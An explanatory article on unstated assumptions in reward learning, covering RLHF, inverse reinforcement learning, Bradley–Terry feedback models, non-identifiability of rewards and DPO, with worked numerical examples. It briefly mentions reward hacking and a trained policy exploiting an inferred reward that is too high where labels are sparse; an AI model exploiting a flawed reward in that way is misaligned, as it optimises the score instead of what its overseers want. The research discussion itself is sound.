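# Unstated assumptions in reward learning methods

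## What reward learning is and what counts as an assumption

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback, then train a machine to pursue it. They are useful because reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, needs a numerical reward to tell good behaviour from bad, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the examples of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Reward learning instead infers the reward from data, which requires an assumption about how the data arose.

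### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on that state and action. A reward function gives each step a number saying how good it is. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a probability for each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

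G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and after many random attempts the agent learns to heat the room when it is cold. Reward learning is for tasks where, unlike in this example, the designer cannot easily write down the reward.

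### Demonstrations and comparisons

The older way to get a reward function is to infer it from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner watches behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. To do this, it needs a rule linking behaviour to reward, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioural model. Most IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, or chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best, or maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping behaviour random. Although this bonus sounds odd as a description of a person, Skalse and Abate defend it with the example of two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster but with several connections to miss. A traveller who knows that mistakes happen may sensibly take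 the direct train, and the bonus roughly captures that preference for plans that still work after a mistake.

All of these are simple compared with real human behaviour, and Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification (a mismatch between the assumed model and how people behave) in nearly every application. How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. A wrong reward that produces the right movements is good enough for an engineer who only wants a robot to copy a skill, but not for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator values.

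The other main method learns rewards from comparisons. In Christiano and colleagues' system, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that predict those choices, while a policy trains on the network's current output. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. Another 900, which took less than an hour of human time, taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is far from obvious how to write a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists among the advantages of such feedback that a person can give it without being able to perform the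 task well, as long as they can judge it.

### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the name for reward modelling followed by policy training. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in three steps:

1. Collect feedback. A starting model generates examples x, and a person H responds to each with feedback y = f(H, x, ε), where ε stands for random noise.
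2. Fit the reward model. Training adjusts a network until its scores predict the feedback as closely as possible.
3. Optimise the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the starting model so that its outputs earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

In language models, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. The answer gets a single score, which most implementations don't discount. The penalty in the last step is normally a KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones. Lambert also gives the quantities for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the standard recipe: instruction tuning on roughly 10,000 examples to make the model answer questions at all, then training a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning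 on 31,000 prompts. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training. Some rounds use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check of the answer, say to a mathematics problem, replaces the reward model.

### Choosing a feedback model and inverting it

Demonstrations and comparisons look like different problems, but the inference has the same shape in both. The designer chooses a feedback model, P(feedback | reward), which is the probability that a person would give this piece of feedback if this reward function were the one they had in mind. The learner then runs the model in reverse. By Bayes' rule,

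P(reward | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | reward) × P(reward),

where P(reward) is what the learner believed beforehand. The full calculation is often intractable, so many systems settle for the one reward function that makes the observed feedback most probable.

The commonest feedback model is the Boltzmann rule. A person facing a set of options picks option c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

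where the sum runs over every available option c′. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option almost every time. With two options and β = 1 the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G_A − G_B))).

If clip A has a return of 3 and clip B a return of 2, the probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Returns of 103 and 102 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the returns.

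Inverting the formula gives the difference in return implied by a person's choices, and this difference depends on the assumed feedback model. Suppose a person picks clip A 73 times out of 100. Setting β = 1 gives a difference of about 1 between the two returns, while β = 0.5 gives about 2. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that human error does not disappear when the right answer is obvious. With β = 1, that assumption raises the difference to about 1.13. The count of 73 does not favour any of these estimates, which differ only because of what the designer assumed about the rater. Whether people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model at all is also disputed.

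Some of these assumptions are harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, at least if no penalty term competes with the reward, so a learner can have β wrong by a constant factor and still train the right behaviour. But if raters are careful about some questions and careless about others, a single β makes the carelessly judged differences look smaller than they are. The learned reward then has the wrong relative differences as well as the wrong scale.

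*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the Boltzmann rule can model many kinds of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice the person made from a set of options, approximately rationally for the reward they had in mind. Only trajectories have rewards, so the designer also needs a "grounding", which translates each option into robot behaviour. For a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen, and they need no translation. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have performed. For a correction, where someone pushes a robot's arm in mid-movement, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push translates into the robot's original path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point. For an off switch, the options are to press it or leave it alone, and pressing it translates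 into a trajectory in which the robot stands still from then on. In every case, the return of the chosen trajectory goes into the exponent in the numerator, and the returns of the alternatives go into the sum in the denominator.

Because the framework is so general, the designer often has to guess which options the person was choosing from. A comparison shows them on the screen, but a demonstration doesn't show which ones the demonstrator had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, if a driver never takes a shortcut because she hasn't heard of it, a learner that includes the shortcut among her options would infer that she dislikes it. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

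*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this formalism, but it models demonstrations differently. It applies the Boltzmann rule to one action at a time, based on the expected return after each action, while Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to whole trajectories. Both versions count as Boltzmann-rational, but they are in general different feedback models, so readers can't tell from the name alone which one a method uses.

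### Where assumptions enter

A reward-learning result can rest on assumptions about the feedback, the rewards the learner can represent, and the evaluation. Keeping these separate helps because they fail for different reasons and require different experiments.

Assumptions in the feedback model are about the person giving the feedback. According to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the typical assumption is that the teacher is optimal, or optimal with some noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out a less obvious assumption: several earlier papers that model humans more realistically, as fallible, still "assume the human policy to be fixed over time". Casper and colleagues criticise their own formula, y = f(H, x, ε), on similar grounds. There is rarely a single human H, people respond differently in different contexts, and they respond to a rendering of the example,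 such as a flat video of a three-dimensional scene. Their corrected formula makes these factors explicit by giving each its own symbol.

Assumptions in the reward class concern the learner, which can only return a reward function it can express. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. If the person cares about noise and noise is not among the features, no amount of feedback will add it, and the learner will attribute the person's choices to the features it has. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the reward depends on the last four frames, so it can't capture a preference about anything earlier. The broadest assumption in this class is that some reward function captures the person's preferences; Skalse and Abate cite their own earlier work, which gives natural preferences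 that no reward function can express. The class also covers identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would single out one reward function or only a set of them. Behaviour alone is not enough to single out one.

Some assumptions come from the evaluation and concern neither the person nor the learner. Many simulated robotics tasks end the episode when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues noticed that such rules "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not observable", so an agent might learn to stay upright with little help from its human raters. They therefore removed variable-length episodes, replacing the termination rules with a penalty that the agent had to learn. A direct way to check for such leaks is to train the agent on a reward that carries no information about the task, such as a constant, zero or random one, and see how well it does.

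Evaluations can also be set up so that the feedback model is guaranteed to be true. Much research replaces the human rater with a scripted teacher, a program that labels comparisons using the benchmark's true reward, which is hidden from the learner and used for scoring. Christiano and colleagues used both such a program and human contractors. If the program labels comparisons by the same rule that the learner assumes, a good score is evidence that the inference works under that rule, but not that people follow it.

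### What "unstated" and "depends on" mean

An unstated assumption is one that a method or its test relies on but that the claims for the method leave out. It may well be true. Kaufmann and colleagues identify one that is central to RLHF, where the function that the learner fits to comparisons is "(tacitly) assumed" to lead to the same optimal policy as the true reward. An assumption also counts as unstated if a paper discloses it in an appendix but omits it from the main claims. For example, an abstract may say that a method learns without a reward function even though the labels came from a program that used one.

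*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) is an example of a paper that states an assumption explicitly. Its experiments simulate human labels, and an appendix specifies which preference model generates them and why the more usual model matches human judgements poorly. It also gives a drawback of the chosen model, which is that comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to work out which step deserved the credit. The paper explains that it chose this model because the experiments test whether a method can repair a faulty reward function, and a poor model of the rater would have confounded this with whether the method can learn from mistaken labels.

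A method's gain is its score minus the baseline's. A reported gain depends on an assumption if the gain shrinks when an experimenter breaks the assumption and holds all else fixed. Suppose a method scores 80 and the baseline scores 60 when the labels are clean, and they score 65 and 45 when a fifth of the labels are wrong. Both scores depend on clean labels, but the 20-point gain does not. If the method had scored 50 with the noisy labels instead of 65, the gain would have fallen to 5 points, so three quarters of it would have depended on clean labels.

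This is the logic of an ablation study, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring the change in performance. In one of several ablations, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. Performance was poor, and in the game Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The original result therefore depended on collecting new labels as the agent's behaviour changed.

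Such experiments are less common than they should be. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises papers that propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes a single change produced the whole improvement, though it grants that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. An ablation's results also apply only to the benchmark used and the size of violation tested. The size of the violation matters a good deal in reward learning. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard behavioural models tolerate some errors, but that a mild mistake about the demonstrator's discount factor, or about how the environment responds to actions, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

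## Why behaviour alone cannot determine a reward

A wrong feedback model would matter less if enough data could expose the error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot do this, however much of it is observed. They assume that the learner knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. They then show that this knowledge is compatible with any reward function.

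### Planners and rewards

The argument assumes that a person has a reward function R and some way of turning it into behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner, p. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the person's policy is π = p(R). The planner includes all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The argument also assumes that the learner sees only π. Any planner–reward pair that produces π therefore fits everything the learner will ever see, so the next question is how many such pairs there are.

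Take a woman who orders a drink every morning and always chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs predict this:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: orders tea whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Tea |

All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, but they imply different things for a machine that has to order for her. If she is rational, it should order tea, and if she is anti-rational, it should order coffee. If her planner ignores reward, her orders carry no information about what she likes.

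The table could be much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns the one into the other. The proof takes a line: choose the planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward it receives. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over planners, and it has no value until someone supplies P(p). A feedback model does exactly that, usually by putting all the probability on a single planner.

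Leaving P(p) open can lead to high regret, which is how much less return a policy earns than the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result showing that, whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1. A machine that always orders tea has a regret of 2 per drink if the woman values tea at −1 and coffee at 1. Flipping a coin lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1 per drink, and no other strategy does better.

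### Why more environments do not help

Watching the woman in other cafés does not distinguish the pairs. Suppose one café has run out of tea and she orders juice instead of coffee. The rational reading now gives juice a reward of 0.5, between the other two. The anti-rational reading gives it −0.5, and a planner that picks the lowest reward on offer also takes tea first, then juice, then coffee. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. So (−p)(−R) = p(R) for every planner and reward, and the rational and anti-rational pairs agree in every environment. The indifferent planner also still fits her behaviour, because it is only a list of what she does in each situation, and a new café adds a line to the list.

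Asking her what she prefers does not help either, because her answer is another action that her planner produces. An anti-rational speaker who preferred coffee would say "tea". Comparisons and ratings have the same problem.

### Why a simplicity prior does not pick out the true pair

When many hypotheses fit the data equally well, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy π, and the instruction to do so is very short, so no compatible planner-reward pair can be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because they need only π and a few extra lines of code. One is the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another combines a greedy planner, which always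 takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. A third negates that reward and uses a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward.

That much is proven, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly. The claim that the true pair is more complex is only a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. They argue that a reasonable pair has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, so a faithful planner would need numbers for both. They add that cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

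These reasons show that the true pair is complex, but they don't quite establish the conjecture. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might work by applying a human-like planner to a human-like reward. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they would have to contain it. The sign-flipped version of the true pair is harder to rule out, because a program that minimises costs need be no longer than one that maximises rewards. A preference for short programs therefore gives little reason to expect the right sign. Simplicity still fails to identify the true pair if running time is counted as well as length, or if the complexity of the planner or the reward is limited separately.

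### Normative assumptions

A normative assumption can decide between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann use this term for an assumption about the planner or the reward function that nobody could deduce from observation alone. The Boltzmann rule is one, since any β above zero rules out the anti-rational tea drinker by assumption rather than evidence. They call these assumptions "normative" because they encode beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without extra premises.

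People constantly rely on assumptions about how others behave to infer what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that two tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. An onlooker could probably tell which is right by watching Alice in other situations, but only by assuming a great deal about how people behave. Inspecting her decision procedure could also help, by showing whether she was estimating the cards or reading Bob, but someone would still have to establish what different parts of her brain represent.

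### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Suppose the learner has the right planner, say a Boltzmann rule with the right β. Much of the ambiguity disappears, but not all of it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares the economists' version of the problem with the machine-learning one, gives the reason in an equation. With β = 1,

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′),

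where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows. Behaviour reveals how actions compare within a state, but not the overall level of value there. The reward is therefore only partially identifiable, and the learner is left with a set of candidates.

One way to move around inside that set is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define a new reward

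R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

After discounting, the bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it one step later. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so the returns of all trajectories from the same start change by the same amount.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent that can go straight to its destination or pass through another state on the way. To put numbers on it, let a delivery robot travel to a depot either directly or by way of a charger, with γ = 0.9, a potential of 20 at the charger and 0 elsewhere:

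| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to depot | 5 | 5 |
| Start to charger | 0 | 18 |
| Charger to depot | 6 | −14 |
| Return via the charger, γ = 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Return via the charger, γ = 0.99 | 5.94 | 4.14 |

At γ = 0.9, the detour beats the direct route by 0.4 under both rewards, so a robot trained on either would behave the same way. But the shaped reward is badly misleading about what the robot's owner values, because it makes it look as if the owner highly valued the charger and wanted to avoid deliveries.

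The other source of ambiguity is S′-redistribution, where S′ denotes the next state. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Neither change affects how policies rank, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, with the same discount factor. If the learner instead assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, more ambiguity remains. Seeing all the optimal actions is enough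 to recover the best policies but usually not to rank the others, just as knowing that someone always orders tea doesn't show whether she prefers coffee or juice.

### When the environment or the discount changes

The last row of the robot table shows that the harmless ambiguity becomes harmful when γ changes. At γ = 0.99, the detour is still worth more than 5 under the original reward but less than 5 under the shaped one, so the two rewards favour different routes. With a larger potential, a smaller change in γ would cause the same reversal.

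Changed dynamics can do the same through S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to move right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work likewise. One reward function could give 1 for each of those three outcomes. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal slip, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse these signs for moves to the left, they are equivalent on the slippery grid. Once the agent stops slipping, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

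Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour rank policies in the new environment as differently from each other as their measure allows. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. These worst-case results show that bad candidates exist, but not that an algorithm will choose one. Restricting the rewards the learner may consider can remove some of these candidates, but this helps only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. If rewards depend only on the state and action, for example, S′-redistribution on its own becomes impossible, although a form of shaping that depends on the dynamics is still possible.

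A common response is to pick one member of the set by convention, for example by fixing the reward of a reference action at zero in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out two such normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. A convention gives the learner a unique answer but no new information about the person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the randomness-bonus model exactly under some reward. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the person plans as the model assumes, and if they don't, the normalised reward may not be theirs.

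### What extra environments can settle

Extra environments help when the planner is known, but not when it is unknown. Earlier work showed that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the shaping ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. It cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the reward, then requests demonstrations where it estimates they will be most informative.

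In a test with 100 random mazes, active choice without the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to match what simple rotation achieved with 100. In another test, Villin and colleagues gave the learner ten environments of varied similarity and measured its worst shortfall across 1,000 unseen ones. After 100 demonstrations, the shortfall (multiplied by 100) was 12.6 for active choice without the initial cycle, 19.6 for rotation and 24.4 for reward learning in a single environment. Directly copying the expert from a single environment gave a shortfall of 20.0. In this test, a reward learned in one environment therefore transferred worse than imitation, although transfer is one of the main reasons for learning a reward.

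More data cannot close the whole gap. Villin and colleagues bound the shortfall in a new environment by two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second depends on aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the training environments, so only a different choice of training environments can reduce it.

The method also assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a randomness bonus of known strength, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The simulated experts were built to satisfy these assumptions. If the assumed strength is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error term. The maze experiment shows how much the learner's conclusions depend on the assumed model of the expert. The learner often chose mazes with no reachable goal, where the expert wandered at random, and inferred from the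 wandering that all the reachable squares were equally good, but a person might wander because they were lost. An expert that sought low reward instead of high, paired with a reward of the opposite sign, would also have produced the same demonstrations in all 100 mazes.

### How much has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". They hope that a few weak assumptions about the planner and reward will make it possible to learn the rest from data, an approach Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 by learning people's biases. If we assume that the tea drinker picks the better drink more often than not, we can learn which drink she prefers. We can't learn how much she prefers it, but a machine doesn't need that information to order for her. Skalse and Abate's robustness theorems extend this point to whole policies in a fixed environment. Economists sometimes fix the reward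 and infer beliefs instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server in a game, whose reward is assumed to be 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. The server's choices then reveal the server's beliefs, given some restrictions on what those beliefs may be.

A machine may also be able to act without knowing which reward is correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward that fits the feedback and choose whatever does best under the least favourable one. If the delivery robot had to act at γ = 0.99 with only the two rewards in the table as candidates, maximising the worst-case return would send it straight to the depot for a guaranteed 5. If the original reward is the true one, that is 0.94 less than the robot could have earned. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*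 (2025) applies a related approach to prediction, working out which actions remain possible for an agent when several models of its beliefs and goals fit what it has done. Such methods are useful only when the set is small enough. With no assumption about the planner, the set contains every reward function, and the machine has no basis for choosing between tea and coffee.

So some assumption is unavoidable, but the theorem does not show that every assumption is equally bad. It ranks all compatible pairs equally because it uses only the policy as evidence. People have other grounds for judging one another, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these judgements often agree, which suggests that people share many normative assumptions. Assuming that a woman who orders tea every morning likes tea might be wrong, since she may be avoiding coffee on her doctor's advice. But it is far more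 credible than assuming that she hates tea and always orders what she hates.

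## Methods presented as free of assumptions, and what they assume

Without assumptions, behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so a method that drops one assumption must rely on others. Recent papers claim that their methods work without a model of human bias, without rewards, without a reward model or without the Bradley–Terry model. Each method does remove something, and the papers usually state which assumptions remain, but often only in the body, and later summaries sometimes omit them.

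### Learning without a model of human bias

Researchers often suggest using deep learning to "avoid mathematical models of human behavior that are fraught with specific assumptions". Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) test this suggestion in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They train a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, adjusting it until it reproduces the demonstrators' behavior. They then hold the network fixed and search for the reward function that makes its output match a new demonstration.

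"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" acknowledges that its method cannot work without assumptions. The first is that a demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. The paper calls this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. It is also insufficient, because someone who consistently sought the lowest reward would satisfy it. The paper therefore also assumes either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward for some of the tasks. In the near-optimal version, the network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent and then adapts to the demonstrators.

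The test used twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator on small grids. Six were noiseless: an optimal planner and five biased ones, such as a short-sighted planner that ignores distant rewards and an overconfident one that underrates the risk of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results within each group gives:

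| Learner | Noiseless | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learns the planner from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, learns the planner with neither aid | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planning algorithm, assumes near-optimality | 96 | 48 | 72 |

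Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but it failed almost completely without the near-optimal start or the known rewards. The failure would have been hard to notice from how well the learner predicted behaviour. On grids with the walls moved, the learner that scored 3% predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, while the version with a near-optimal start predicted only 64%. The learner with the worse reward made the better predictions, which the impossibility result allows.

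Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a network. That holds for the noiseless demonstrators, where the exact algorithm scored 96% even though it was wrong about five of the six. With noisy demonstrators, its score dropped to 48%, well below the learned planners. In these grids, being wrong about the noise lowered the score far more than being wrong about the bias. An exact algorithm that modeled the noise correctly might have done better still, but the comparison doesn't include one.

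Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do without the planner. They train a network on pairs of behaviour and reward to map behaviour directly to reward, and they claim that the class of behaviour "need not be known or modeled". The method can learn from behaviour on which a method that assumes competent demonstrations would fail. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached towards the goal without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal, a policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82. Training on the true reward gave 0.90, and methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less. The method also came close to the maximum for every demonstrator on Shah and colleagues' grids.

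A dataset replaces the behaviour model. Someone must already know the rewards in it, and it must come from the same population that the learner will meet later. Schwarzer and colleagues state the second condition in their abstract. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 reward-labelled states. With demonstrations that circled the wrong position, cutting this to 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task lowered the pick-and-place score from 0.78 to 0.02. Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that with unlimited data the method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided that the labelled states cover the whole task and the network can represent the right answer. When coverage was poor in practice, the inferred reward was sometimes too high in places the labels had missed, which a policy could exploit.

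In Bayesian terms, the dataset supplies both the feedback model and the prior over rewards. The network could learn to interpret a tea drinker who always orders what she hates if the training set contained enough people like her, with their real tastes recorded. If it contained only ordinary customers, the network would infer that she likes tea, and the theorem's guarantee would not cover her because she comes from a different population. Someone also has to record those tastes. The experiments took rewards from the simulator, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave estimating them from human signals to future work. One could assign people goals and watch them, but that assumes they pursue assigned goals the same way they pursue their own.

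### Learning without rewards

In-context reinforcement learning trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on many tasks so that it can handle a new task after reading a few examples of behaviour in that task, without any change to its weights. The examples normally include rewards. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rewards with comparisons and describes the result as "completely reward-free pretraining and deployment". The paper defines "reward-free" to mean that the model never observes a numerical reward, and in that sense the claim is true.

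The comparisons in Dong and colleagues' experiments nevertheless come from a reward function. In the version with step-by-step feedback, a program compares two actions in the same state using the Bradley–Terry model, with each action's optimal advantage in place of a clip's return. The optimal advantage is the change in expected return from taking that action instead of the best one and acting optimally afterwards. Computing this requires both the true reward and an optimal policy. For a task with a simulated robot arm, where no formula is available, they train a conventional agent on the true reward until it stops improving and estimate the advantages from what it has learned. They take the actions to compare from partly trained versions of that agent. They disclose in the main text that the labels come from a hidden reward and give the details in appendices.

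A teacher who answers by optimal advantage has, in effect, already solved the task. This matters for one of the paper's more surprising results: on the robot task, the model trained on step comparisons beat a baseline with full access to rewards and optimal actions. Dong and colleagues suggest that optimal actions are less informative as labels when actions are continuous. Another possible reason is that advantages show which action is better in the long run, while the rewards in the baseline's examples describe only the current step. Labelling the same steps by immediate reward would help separate the two explanations. The paper also lists the target position among the agent's observations in the robot task. If the trained models received it, they could have located the goal without inferring it from the comparisons.

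Dong and colleagues say that their method makes no assumption about how preferences arise, and that the Bradley–Terry formula in its training objective is only a convenient way to turn comparisons into a learning signal. The method will run on any comparisons, but the experiments use labels generated by a program that follows the same formula, so they can't show how well the method works when people's preferences don't follow it.

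It is also hard to imagine people providing this many labels. With 45 training tasks, 1,000 trajectories per task and 150 steps per trajectory, the step-level robot dataset contains 6.75 million comparisons. After this training, a new task needs at most three trajectories. At Christiano and colleagues' rate of about 700 comparisons per task, 45 separate runs would have used about 31,500. Dong and colleagues propose language models as cheap annotators and include a pilot study. Using them would remove the hidden reward, but it would also require assuming that a language model would label robot movements as the user would.

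### Learning without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to merge the last two steps of RLHF by training the policy directly on the comparisons, "without explicit reward modeling or reinforcement learning". Their method, usually called DPO, is now a common way to train language models on preferences.

The derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective for a prompt x and an answer y:

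maximise E[r(x,y)] − τ·KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, normally the starting model, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. (Most papers write β for τ, but β already stands for the rationality coefficient here.) If π may be any probability distribution over answers, the maximum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

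r(x,y) = τ·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ·log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(τ·log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − τ·log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The policy is now the only unknown, and training adjusts it until this formula predicts the comparisons as well as possible. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and 73% of raters prefer the first. The implied difference in reward is about 1, so at τ = 0.5 the trained model should make the first answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second.

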